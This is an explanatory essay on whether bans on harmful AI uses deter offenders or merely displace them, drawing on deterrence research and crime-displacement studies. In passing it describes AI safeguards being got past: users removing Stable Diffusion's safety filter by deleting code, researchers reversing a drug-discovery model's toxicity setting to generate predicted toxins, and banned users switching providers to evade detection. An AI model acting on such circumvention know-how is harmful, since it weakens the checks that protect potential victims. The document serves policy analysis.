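# Do bans on dangerous uses of AI deter malicious actors or only displace them?

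## What a ban on an AI use is, and why critics say it only moves misuse

Some people use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, and governments and AI companies respond in part with use bans. A use ban is a rule, in a law or in a provider's terms of use, that forbids people to use AI for a given purpose and attaches a penalty. For example, a company may forbid its customers to plan cyberattacks with its chatbot, and a parliament may make it a crime to publish a faked sexual image of a real person. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that make such images, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

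Critics object that such rules only move the misuse. They argue that people who intend harm ignore the rule or switch to another tool, leaving victims no better off. This is called displacement, in which misuse prevented in one form reappears with another tool, place, time, target, method or offender. The objection combines several claims, and critics often apply it to measures that work in quite different ways.

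### One app, three ways to act against it

A "nudifier" app turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. As Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a user only has to upload someone else's picture from a yearbook or social media post to get back, within minutes, a version in which that person appears undressed. The app relies on an image-generating model, which may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it without the maker's supervision. Users find the app through an app store or search engine, and other companies host it and process the payments.

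A legislature can respond with a use ban, which makes it an offence to create or share the images. The app still works, so anyone willing to risk the penalty can upload a photograph. The ban therefore protects a victim only if it deters the would-be offender.

An access control instead keeps everyone, including honest users, from obtaining a capability, whatever they intend to do with it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of OpenAI, which filtered sexual images out of the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2 so that the model would be bad at producing them. A developer can also add safeguards that make the service refuse harmful requests, and can keep the model's files on its own servers.

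The remaining approach raises the attack cost without changing the law or the app. The attack cost is the money, time and skill an attacker must spend for one success, including failed attempts. Suppose a social media company deletes uploads that match digital fingerprints of known abusive images. If a user needs ten minutes to open an account and post a picture, and the filter catches four in five abusive posts, one success takes five attempts on average, or fifty minutes instead of ten. In general, the attack cost is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds, so a defender can raise the first or lower the second.

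In practice, the boundary between the last two depends on the user. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The filter was an access control for people who never looked at the code, but only a very small attack cost for those who did.

### Three kinds of use ban

Use bans differ in whom they address. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, sort responses to criminal misuse of generative AI into new criminal offences, legal duties for providers, and rules that providers adopt voluntarily. Use bans can be divided in much the same way.

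Some bans punish the person who uses AI to do harm. Fiorinelli and Zucca discuss an Italian bill under which anyone who harms another person by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices without consent would face one to five years in prison. The bill would also increase the penalty for existing crimes when the offender used AI in certain ways, such as to deceive. Under either clause, the authorities would have to identify a specific person and prove what that person did.

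A ban on supplying a tool threatens whoever makes or sells it. The EU ban on nudification apps, for example, bars providers from placing AI systems on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its signatories to punish people who intentionally make or sell a program designed primarily for committing cybercrimes. Fiorinelli and Zucca reason that if lawmakers extended this approach to AI, makers would be liable only for tools developed mainly for crime. That would put the maker of a nudifier at risk, but not the maker of a general image model that some customers abuse.

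When suppliers obey a supply ban, it has the same effect as an access control, since users can't find the tool in the app store. It is still a ban because it depends on suppliers fearing the penalty, and an anonymous supplier in another country may have little to fear.

Terms of use are the provider's own rules. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, the legal commentator de Mello Barreto (2025) describes how companies enforce them. A company scans conversations for signs of misuse, flags risky users, and then warns them, restricts what they can do or closes their accounts. It has an advantage over the police because the evidence passes through its own servers. But its heaviest penalty is closing an account, which cannot stop a person from running an open-weight model on a computer at home.

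### Where each approach acts on the path to harm

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They break it into steps they call the Misuse Chain. An actor first acquires capabilities, not all of which involve AI. For example, a person who has a computer-designed toxin on a screen still needs the ingredients to make it. The actor then carries out the misuse, which causes harm by some route, such as classmates seeing an image. Afterwards, others respond by punishing the offender or helping the victim.

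Access controls act on the AI capabilities at the start of the chain. Measures that raise the attack cost can also act at that stage, on the non-AI inputs. For example, Anderljung and Hazell mention that social media platforms could require identification or a small fee for each account, which would make a large network of fake accounts expensive. More often, such measures act between the misuse and the harm, as the upload filter does.

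A use ban is harder to place in the chain. Punishment is part of the response, at the end, after the harm has happened. It can prevent harm only by deterrence, which means that people foresee the punishment and, at the start of the chain, decide against the offence because of it. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of Anderljung and Hazell's argument, therefore classes the prosecution of people who make explicit images of minors as a response to harm, and gives deterrence of future attempts as one of its purposes. Supply bans and account closures also have a more direct effect, because they take tools away from people and so act partly on capabilities.

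Writers on AI policy disagree about which step in the chain leading to misuse deserves the most effort, a dispute closely related to the one about displacement. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz favors punishing harmful conduct and leaving model development alone. It argues that courts convict murderers whatever weapon they used, and that lawmakers do not write a separate legal code for making hammers. Anderljung and Hazell also prefer to act late in the chain where they can, because people who act late know more about what the user did. They would restrict capabilities when the possible harm is very large, when later measures are not enough, or when a restriction can single out the misuse.

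*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) calls for more attention to adapting society to what AI systems can do, as a complement to changing the systems. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) goes further and recommends strengthening defences rather than restricting offensive capabilities wherever possible. Much of this would make attacks harder or more expensive, although adaptation also includes recovery after an attack, which would not.

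### Four kinds of actor

Arguments about "malicious actors" tend to treat very different people as one group. Four kinds matter here.

Casual misusers act on impulse or out of spite, using whatever tool is easily available. The standard example is a pupil who puts a classmate's yearbook photograph through a nudifier app. Such a pupil has no technical skill and no plan, and is easy to find.

Profit-driven offenders treat misuse as a business. In a Hong Kong case reported in February 2024 and retold by Fiorinelli and Zucca, a finance worker at a multinational firm joined a video conference with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). The worker transferred 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about 25.6 million US dollars, to the fraudsters. Fraudsters who can earn that much from one call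 will put a good deal of time and money into the next.

A committed attacker, such as a lone person who wants to kill a great many people, accepts serious hardship and risk to do harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 reversed the setting that made a drug-discovery model avoid toxic molecules. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, they had a list of more than 40,000 predicted toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers meant to show a danger, but somebody else could repeat the exercise and then look for a way to make one of the substances.

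A state-backed actor, such as a state hacking unit that wants to get into another country's power grid, has a government's money, staff and protection. Its members take orders from the government that could most easily arrest them.

### The displacement argument in four premises

Put carefully, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. The threatened punishment does not change the decision to offend.
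2. People whom the ban blocks look for another way to the same end.
3. Another way, a substitute, exists at little extra cost.
4. The substitute does as much harm as the banned means.

Therefore the ban reduces no harm.

The first premise rules out deterrence. The other three concern people whom the ban blocks from using an AI tool, because a provider has closed their account or a supplier has withdrawn the app. Someone who gives up the tool for fear of the law but commits the offence by other means belongs in this group too, since the offence still takes place.

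Invented numbers show how the premises combine. Take 100 would-be offenders who would each do the same amount of harm. Fear of punishment makes 10 of them give up. Of the remaining 90, half carry on with the banned tool and the ban blocks the other 45. Of those 45, 36 look for another way and 27 find one they can afford, but the substitute does only half as much harm. The total comes to 45 plus 13.5, or 58.5 where it would have been 100. In symbols, the share of harm that remains is

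(1 − d) × [(1 − b) + b × s × f × h]

where d is the share of would-be offenders whom the threat deters, b the share of the rest whom the ban blocks, s the share of blocked people who search for a substitute, f the share of searchers who find one, and h the relative harm, meaning the harm done with the substitute divided by the harm done with the banned means. The critics' conclusion follows when d is zero and s, f and h are all one. If a single premise fails, the ban prevents some harm, provided that it blocks anyone at all and that h is not above one. Each letter stands for a quantity that somebody could in principle measure, and its value may differ greatly between the pupil and the hacking unit.

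Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) support the critics' view of punishment in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They write that "awareness exists, but deterrence does not" among many users of the websites they studied, though they leave open whether more active enforcement would change that. Curl and Rozenshtein think the effect of punishment depends on the offender. They think rules aimed at users work best when the harm is intentional and the threat of punishment is likely to deter, and less well against foreign or anonymous offenders. By that reasoning, the threat could deter the pupil but not the state hacking unit. It would also be unlikely to deter a lone attacker who expects to die in the attack.

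Whether blocked users look for another tool depends on how motivated they are. De Mello Barreto warns that users banned by one provider can move to another model, or use several at once to avoid detection. Fraud crews fit this description well because they make their living from fraud. A pupil who acted on a whim may lose interest if finding another tool takes even one more search. Anderljung and Hazell also imply that motivation matters when they write, about fraudulent emails, that attackers "with enough motivation" could probably retrain a model to get around its restrictions.

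The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes the fullest case that a substitute will be available. The price of the best AI model keeps rising, but the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months, and expect hostile states to catch up about as fast.

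Toner directs this argument at access controls, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, but it applies at least as strongly to use bans, since a person with a capable model at home needs no provider's permission. Toner still supports modest delays, because defenders can use the time to prepare. Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people able to do such harm is worthwhile even if some determined people train their own toxin-predicting models.

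That leaves the harm done by the substitute, which depends largely on what the substitute is. Ding and colleagues call the present effort against sexual deepfakes a game of whack-a-mole, in which one image, model or app disappears and another soon takes its place. They blame scattered and inconsistent measures and want better coordination, so they do not share the critics' conclusion. If the pupil moves from one nudifier to an equally good one, the relative harm is one and the critics are right. If the nearest alternative is ordinary photo-editing software, the pupil would probably produce a worse image, or none. Anderljung and Hazell point out that realistic fakes used to take a great deal of time and usually reached a small audience.

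The relative harm can also exceed one. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that when new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the established ones may shift activity to less scrupulous providers. A user who moves from a service with safeguards and records to one with neither may do more damage than before, in which case the ban leaves victims worse off.

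## Deterrence: when the threat of punishment changes a decision

The displacement argument starts from the claim that the threatened punishment does not change the decision to offend. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how a threat could change it. In 1968 he described crime as a choice that people make by comparing costs and benefits. In simple form, a person offends if

G > C + p × S

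where G is the gain from the offence, C the effort and expense of committing it, p the chance of punishment and S the cost of the punishment to the offender. S can include a fine, years in prison or a lost job, all converted into money.

Suppose a fraud brings in 1,000 dollars, takes 100 dollars' worth of effort and carries a punishment that the fraudster would pay 20,000 dollars to avoid. If the chance of punishment is 3 percent, the expected punishment is 600 dollars and the fraudster can expect to gain 300 dollars. At 6 percent, the expected punishment is 1,200 dollars and the fraudster can expect to lose 300. The fraud stops being profitable when the chance of punishment reaches (1,000 − 100) / 20,000, or 4.5 percent.

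People differ in what they stand to gain, how much effort the act takes them and how much they fear punishment, so a ban deters only those for whom it makes the act no longer worthwhile. Its effect also depends on what it adds to existing law. Fraud was already a crime before anyone committed it with AI, so a separate ban on AI fraud changes the calculation only if it raises p or S.

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling S. At a 3 percent chance of punishment, a government could make the fraud unprofitable by catching twice as many fraudsters or by doubling the penalty. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* that Becker preferred heavy penalties because catching more people takes more police. The cheapest policy therefore combines a low chance of punishment with long sentences. If offenders dislike risk, a rare long sentence also deters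 better than a frequent short one with the same average. Tyler (2024) notes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that heavier penalties also appeal to politicians because they cost less than surveillance.

### Certainty against severity

Real offenders seem to respond differently to the certainty and severity of punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews research since the 1960s and concludes that certainty matters much more. An offender goes to prison only after being caught, charged, convicted and sentenced. Nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of getting caught, so Nagin credits the deterrent effect to that and not to the later steps.

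One of the best tests of whether harsher punishment deters crime looks at offenders turning 18. In Florida, they move from juvenile to adult courts at that age and face much heavier punishment. If severity deterred them, offending should drop abruptly at 18. Lee and McCrary followed individual criminal records in Florida and found a drop so small that chance could easily explain it. Young people do seem to notice the change. Using a national survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but she found no convincing change in the offences they admitted to.

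Very long sentences may have some effect. Under California's Three Strikes law, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any further felony. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with people who had also been tried twice for serious felonies but were convicted of a lesser offense in one of the cases. Nagin reports that arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group facing a third strike. Open Philanthropy reworked the data in *The impacts of incarceration on crime* and found a difference of 15 percent, nearly all of it in drug arrests. It also found that the group facing a third strike had fewer earlier arrests, 7.6 on average against 8.5. Even if the law caused the whole difference, the threat of a sentence about four times as long reduced arrests by only 15 percent.

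The evidence on policing is stronger. In a randomized experiment, Sherman and Weisburd doubled police patrols, on average, at some high-crime locations and left them unchanged at similar ones. Total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. Klick and Tabarrok studied the National Mall in Washington during terror alerts, when police presence reportedly rose by half for reasons unrelated to local crime. Crime fell, although Durlauf and Nagin caution that offenders may have waited until the alert was over.

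These results concern crime on the streets and may not apply to a person at a laptop. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops an offence before it begins, and he doubts that better investigation afterwards does much to raise the risk of arrest. He also recounts that when German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Much AI misuse is more like fraud than robbery.

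Some researchers think the case against severity as a deterrent rests on a statistical mistake. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, point out that Becker's theory multiplies the probability of arrest, the probability of conviction and the length of the sentence. If 40 percent of offences lead to an arrest, half of the arrests lead to a conviction and the average sentence is ten years, the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or two years in prison. If any of the three is zero, so is the expected punishment. Many researchers instead add the three together, as if a long sentence could deter without any arrests. Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses and found that those that add the three almost never show an effect of severity, while those that multiply them usually do.

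An arrest without consequences would soon stop frightening anyone, and Nagin agrees. He cites an experiment by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski with people on probation who had fallen behind on court-ordered payments. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, 39 percent of those who received a notice threatening a short stay in jail paid in full within six months, compared with 13 percent of those who did not.

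But this does not show that lengthening an already long sentence helps. A model that contains only the product of the three parts cannot separate their effects, so an effect of arrests alone would look like an effect of all three. Durlauf and Nagin describe another problem with older studies of the certainty of punishment that also applies here. Researchers measure the threat by dividing punishments by recorded offences, and they use the same recorded offences to measure crime, so errors in the crime count can produce a false link between more punishment and less crime.

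*Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, by Kessler and Levitt, tested the effect of severity more directly. It examined Proposition 8, a 1982 California measure that lengthened sentences for certain repeat offenders. These people would have gone to prison anyway, so only deterrence could explain an immediate fall in crime. In the following year, the crimes that the measure covered fell by more than 10 percent relative to similar crimes. However, Durlauf and Nagin report that Kessler and Levitt used figures from only every other year. When Webster, Doob and Zimring included all the years, they found that the decline had begun before the measure took effect. In a review of the economic research, *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to severity.

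### Perceived risk

Becker's condition depends on the offender's own estimate of p. A threat cannot deter people who have never heard of the law, and it hardly deters those who know the law but think nobody enforces it. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), heavier penalties do little to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the punishments for specific crimes. The users of deepfake pornography sites whom Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied seem to doubt enforcement, because many knew of the rules and carried on.

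Publicity can temporarily raise the perceived risk of getting caught. Tyler cites Ross's research on campaigns against drunk driving, in which offences fell after the authorities publicized a crackdown. Drivers then learned that the real risk was still low and went back to their old habits. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the same research, most of the effect faded within a year. Even lasting differences in perceived risk may explain little. In MacCoun's study of drug laws, they accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

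Researchers disagree about how people respond to very small risks of punishment, which much AI misuse probably carries. Tyler cites an estimate by Paternoster that a risk below about 30 percent has little or no influence on behaviour. If so, the fraudster in the example would ignore a rise from 3 to 6 percent, even though it turns a profit into a loss. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) summarizes an opposing argument by Durlauf and Nagin that a small change in a very low perceived risk could have a large effect, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. The drunk-driving campaigns suggest that publicity can raise the perceived risk above the real one, but only briefly.

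Threats seem to work better when they are personal. In August 2006 Italy released more than a third of its prisoners early and suspended the rest of their sentences. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the suspended time on top of the new sentence. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each additional suspended month lowered the share who returned to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points. The average prisoner had 14.5 months suspended, which implies a reduction of about 2.3 points, against a return rate of around 11.5 percent. Open Philanthropy cautions that people with more time suspended had also spent less time in prison, which may have made them less likely to reoffend. Its best guess is still that deterrence explains much of the result, because each prisoner knew exactly how much extra time a new crime would bring. For similar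 reasons, some police forces now warn would-be cyber offenders individually.

### Longer sentences for using a gun

Several legislators want to punish crimes more heavily when the offender used AI. The closest precedent is the gun add-on, an extra prison term for committing a crime such as robbery with a gun. The extra term gives the offender a reason to leave the gun at home, even if the robbery goes ahead.

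The most favourable study is Abrams (2012), *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements*. American states passed their add-on laws at different times, so he could compare crime trends before and after each law. He found that gun robberies fell by roughly 5 percent within the first three years. The laws had no clear effect on gun assaults.

Open Philanthropy doubts even the fall in robberies. Abrams had used data from about 500 of the largest police agencies, covering some 40 percent of the US population. Open Philanthropy extended the data to 3,522 agencies covering 80 percent, and used a different method to fill gaps in the records. The fall after the laws passed was no longer clear, and several of the new estimates showed gun robberies rising. It concludes that add-ons might reduce one kind of gun crime for a time, though even this is uncertain.

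Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, threatened much heavier punishment. When people with felony records committed gun crimes, prosecutors took them to federal court, where sentences were far longer than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig found no deterrent effect when they compared gun homicides in Richmond with those in cities that had followed similar trends, and when they compared adults with juveniles within Richmond.

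One explanation is that courts often don't impose the longer sentences that the laws threaten. Loftin, McDowall and colleagues mostly found no deterrent effect of add-ons, and found that the laws had not lengthened the sentences gun offenders received. According to The Marshall Project's *Politicians still say longer prison sentences prevent gun violence* (2015), the criminologist Michael Tonry observed that judges often shorten the sentence for the underlying crime when they have to add years for the gun.

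### Longer sentences for using AI

Italy has gone furthest. The bill that Fiorinelli and Zucca discussed became Law 132 in September 2025 and took effect on 10 October 2025 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, 2025). Judges can now increase the penalty for any crime in which AI served as an insidious means or made the consequences worse (Apa and Marchisotti, *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*, 2025). Market manipulation with AI carries two to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 6 million euros.

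In the United States, the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would set special penalties for using AI to commit fraud, launder money or impersonate federal officials. Its sponsors mention callers who used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to three foreign ministers. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wire fraud, and 30 years and $2 million for bank fraud. Federal law already allows those prison terms, so for these two offenses the bill would only raise the fines. The last step listed in PolicySoup's overview of the bill is its referral to the House Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A 2024 bill of the same name is defunct, according to AGORA's entry on it.

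The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing guidelines for federal courts, considered a broader change that would have let judges treat the unusual use of "advanced or emerging technologies" as a reason for a longer sentence in fraud cases. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) that the proposal seemed to be aimed at AI without saying so, and that it could one day lengthen a fraudster's sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car. Law360 reported in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* that the Commission left its plans for that part of the guidelines out of the amendments it adopted. The Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) contains no item on AI. The Commission does lengthen sentences for crimes involving particular technologies when Congress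 tells it to. It has approved longer sentences for certain offences involving drones, and these take effect in March 2027 unless Congress intervenes.

Individual states have moved faster. In July 2025 Pennsylvania's governor signed a law that makes it a third-degree felony to use AI-forged likenesses to defraud or injure people (Insurance Journal, 2025). In July 2026 Florida raised the creation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material from a third-degree to a second-degree felony (The Alligator, *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material*, 2026). A Kentucky lawmaker has the more modest aim of stopping defendants from escaping responsibility because they used AI (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026). Florida's attorney general wants to punish the companies whose chatbots help people commit crimes, and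 a company with offices and customers in the state is much easier to find than an anonymous user. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists fines, payments to victims and suspension of a company's activity in Florida.

Suppose that AI raises the takings of the fraud in the earlier example from 1,000 to 1,500 dollars, and that the chance of punishment is 3 percent with or without AI. By Becker's condition, the fraudster will go back to working without AI only if the AI add-on exceeds 500 / 0.03, or about 16,700 dollars, which would nearly double the original penalty of 20,000. If prosecutors can prove the use of AI in only half of the cases, the add-on would have to be twice as large. A robbery victim usually sees the gun, but someone who receives a fraudulent email may not know whether a person or a model wrote it. As more people use AI for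 ordinary writing, an AI add-on would also become more like a general increase in the penalty for fraud, and would give offenders less reason to choose another method.

### What raises and lowers the chance of catching an AI misuser

A person who misuses a commercial AI service leaves traces, which may include an account with an email address or telephone number, a card payment and a timestamped record of every request. The requests can also show what the user intended, which prosecutors often struggle to prove. Because providers scan conversations, they can sometimes notice a plan before anyone is harmed. A provider that tells its users about the scanning resembles Nagin's sentinel more than a detective does, because users know about the scanning when they decide whether to misuse the service.

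These traces become much weaker if the offender opens the account with a false name and a stolen card, and they disappear almost entirely if the offender runs an open-weight model at home. The police then have only the finished product, such as an image or an email, and whatever traces its delivery left. If the offender lives abroad, investigators may know exactly who it is and still be unable to make an arrest, since many countries do not extradite their own citizens.

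A single step that usually fails can make punishment unlikely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that victims or providers report half of all frauds committed with a commercial AI service, and that police can identify a person from the records in 60 percent of the reported cases. Prosecutors charge 40 percent of those people, and courts convict 80 percent of those charged. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6 percent, well above the 4.5 percent at which the fraud in the example stops paying. If the offender uses a model at home and police can identify only 5 percent of such people, the chance drops to 0.8 percent. To offset that drop with a harsher penalty alone, legislators would have to raise it from 20,000 to 112,500 dollars. Even the higher penalty would have no effect on an offender who lives where no court will act.

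### Four kinds of actor

Casual misusers have the least to gain. If a pupil values the amusement of a faked nude at 50 dollars and would pay 5,000 to avoid the consequences, any chance of punishment above 1 percent makes it a bad bargain. Many of those consequences need not come from a court. Nagin stresses that an arrest alone can bring the disapproval of family and friends and a loss of standing. There are also few suspects when the victim is a classmate. But the pupil may never make this calculation. Tyler notes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes, but not for those that express a feeling or arise in the heat of the moment. The Florida birthday study suggests that heavier penalties would make little difference to teenagers. Visible enforcement at school is more promising, since it makes the risk hard to overlook.

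Becker's condition fits profit-driven offenders best because they weigh the gains from a crime against the risk of punishment. A fraudster who lives within reach of the police and uses a commercial service under a traceable name has good reason to stop when the chance of arrest rises. But the largest frauds can be worth committing even if punishment is certain. The callers in the Hong Kong case took 25.6 million dollars. An organizer who could keep 10 million of that and would pay 5 million to avoid prison would still gain from the crime.

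The threat of punishment gives committed attackers almost no reason to stop, since S is close to zero for someone who expects to die. Tyler concludes from research on terrorism that calculations of cost and benefit do not usually drive it, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end it. Provider records can still help the police arrest such a person before the attack, but the arrest prevents the harm without changing the attacker's mind. A high chance of failure may discourage some attackers who do not fear prison.

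State-backed actors are unlikely to be punished while they stay in their own country, because their government protects them. A member of a hacking unit who refuses an order may also face dismissal or prison, so the threat of punishment by a foreign court would have to outweigh the punishment for disobedience as well.

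## Displacement: what counts as moving misuse, and how it is measured

Some people whom the law does not deter still lose the tool because a provider closes their account or a supplier withdraws the app. The second premise of the displacement argument is that these people then look for another way to achieve the same goal. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement since the 1970s, mostly on city streets, by looking at what happens nearby when police patrol one block more heavily or a housing estate gets better locks.

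### Six ways for misuse to move

*Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) lists five forms of displacement that researchers had described by 1981. Offenders may change the place, the time, the target, the method or the type of offence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds a sixth, in which a different person commits the crime. Each form has a counterpart in the misuse of AI.

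| What changes | Ordinary crime | Misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Dealers move to the next corner when police patrol theirs | A user whose account one provider has closed opens an account with another, or a nudifier seller moves to a country without a ban |
| Time | Robbers wait until the patrol has left | A user waits for a crackdown to pass |
| Target | Burglars turn from homes to shops | A fraudster stops imitating the executives of firms that verify calls and imitates pensioners' relatives |
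| Method | Burglars use the front door after a gate closes the back alley | A user runs an open-weight model at home, edits the photograph by hand or writes the fraudulent email without AI |
| Offence | A burglar takes to stealing cars | A pupil who cannot fake a nude spreads a rumour |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A new seller serves the customers of a nudifier that has closed |

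Place and method are hard to tell apart online, because a provider is both the place where a user works and the tool. Someone who moves between two similar image services types the same request on a different site, so it makes sense to count that as a change of place. Running an open-weight model at home is more like a change of method, because it takes suitable hardware and some skill. The distinction matters because researchers know much more about changes of place than about changes of method.

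CREST found a few examples of the rarer forms of displacement. After one scheme to mark property in homes, household burglary fell and commercial burglary rose. Pirates changed their tactics when protection at sea improved. At the port of Rotterdam, tighter security led traffickers to recruit port employees, who got cocaine past the checks or handed over access cards. Criminals might likewise approach the staff of an AI company that makes its service harder to misuse from outside.

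Displacement can still leave victims better off. Barr and Pease called it benign when the new crimes do less harm than the ones they replace, and malign when they do more. Relative harm in the earlier formula is below one when displacement is benign and above one when it is malign. Ratcliffe and Breen also cite Clarke's warning that people sometimes blame displacement for increases in crime that would have happened anyway. For example, misuse of open-weight models could easily grow after a ban because the models keep improving.

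### Why misuse may fall where the ban does not apply

Clarke and Weisburd pointed out in 1994 that a measure can also reduce crime beyond its own boundaries, which they called the diffusion of benefits. Ratcliffe and Breen give two reasons for this, deterrence and discouragement. Offenders are deterred because they do not know exactly where the extra policing stops, so they expect a higher risk of arrest in neighbouring streets too. They are discouraged when the next opportunity seems to take more effort than it is worth.

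Offenders also know of a limited number of opportunities and prefer familiar places, targets and techniques, according to *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The chance that a crime moves to a given spot therefore shrinks with distance from the original one, a pattern the criminologist John Eck called familiarity decay. Even determined offenders need time to explore a new area or learn a new technique, and they commit less crime in the meantime. In drug dealing and prostitution, rivals may already control the neighbouring streets.

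Weisburd and colleagues designed a study to look for displacement, first published in 2006 as *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*. Police in Jersey City concentrated on one prostitution site and one drug market while observers recorded activity there and in the surrounding blocks. Activity fell by 45 percent at the prostitution site and 58 percent at the drug market, according to *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019). It also fell in the surrounding blocks. Researchers interviewed people the police had arrested and found them reluctant to start again elsewhere.

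Similarly, when Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 percent said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some took the obstacle as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. For this group, s in the first section's formula, the share of blocked people who search for a substitute, would be 0.43. However, burglars may act differently from what they tell an interviewer.

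Both reasons for diffusion could apply to AI. A user who reads that one provider reported a customer to the police may assume that every provider does so, but can easily learn otherwise on online forums. A pupil who finds two nudifier apps closed may conclude that no such app works any more, but needs to find only one that does. Publicity about drunk driving lost its effect once drivers learned the real risk, and the same could happen here.

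### Measuring how much crime moved

Bowers and Johnson introduced a standard measure in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares crime in three areas. The target area, A, receives the measure. The buffer area, B, is where displaced crime would most probably go. The control area, C, shows how crime was changing in general. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it began, the quotient is

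(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose that burglaries fall from 1,000 to 600 in the target area and rise from 500 to 600 in the buffer, while the control area has 2,000 in both periods. The numerator is 600/2,000 − 500/2,000 = 0.05 and the denominator is 600/2,000 − 1,000/2,000 = −0.20, so the quotient is −0.25. The 100 additional burglaries in the buffer offset a quarter of the 400-burglary reduction in the target area.

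A quotient of zero means that the buffer did not change relative to the control area. At −1, displacement offsets the entire gain in the target area, and below −1 the measure has done more harm than good. A positive quotient indicates that benefits have spread to the buffer, which is called diffusion, and above 1 the benefit there exceeds the benefit in the target area.

The result can depend heavily on the control area. Suppose burglaries there had fallen by a fifth, from 2,000 to 1,600. Without the measure, the expected numbers would then have been 800 burglaries in the target area and 400 in the buffer. The measure would account for 200 fewer burglaries in the target area and 200 more in the buffer, giving a quotient of −1. An evaluator who ignored the general trend would have credited the measure with preventing 300 burglaries when it had prevented none overall.

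The quotient can also mislead when crime rises in both the target area and the buffer, because the division still gives a positive number, which looks like diffusion. To avoid this mistake, Ratcliffe and Breen report the numerator and denominator as well as the quotient. They applied the method to extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, and found that crime fell in both the target area and the buffer. According to Braga and colleagues' summary, the benefits spread outwards for violence, burglary and drug crime, but some vehicle crime moved.

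The evaluator also has to decide how large the buffer should be. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends keeping it in proportion to the target area. A hundred extra burglaries stand out in an area that normally has 500, but would go unnoticed in one that has 20,000.

### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and redesigned buildings that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. These measures block people without changing what they want, so the review is useful evidence on the second premise. The evaluations contained 574 observations, most of them checks for one form of displacement in one setting. The review found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and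 diffusion of benefits in 27 percent.

The 26 percent is a share of observations, so it does not mean 26 percent of the crime moved. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison of amounts. In those, when crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

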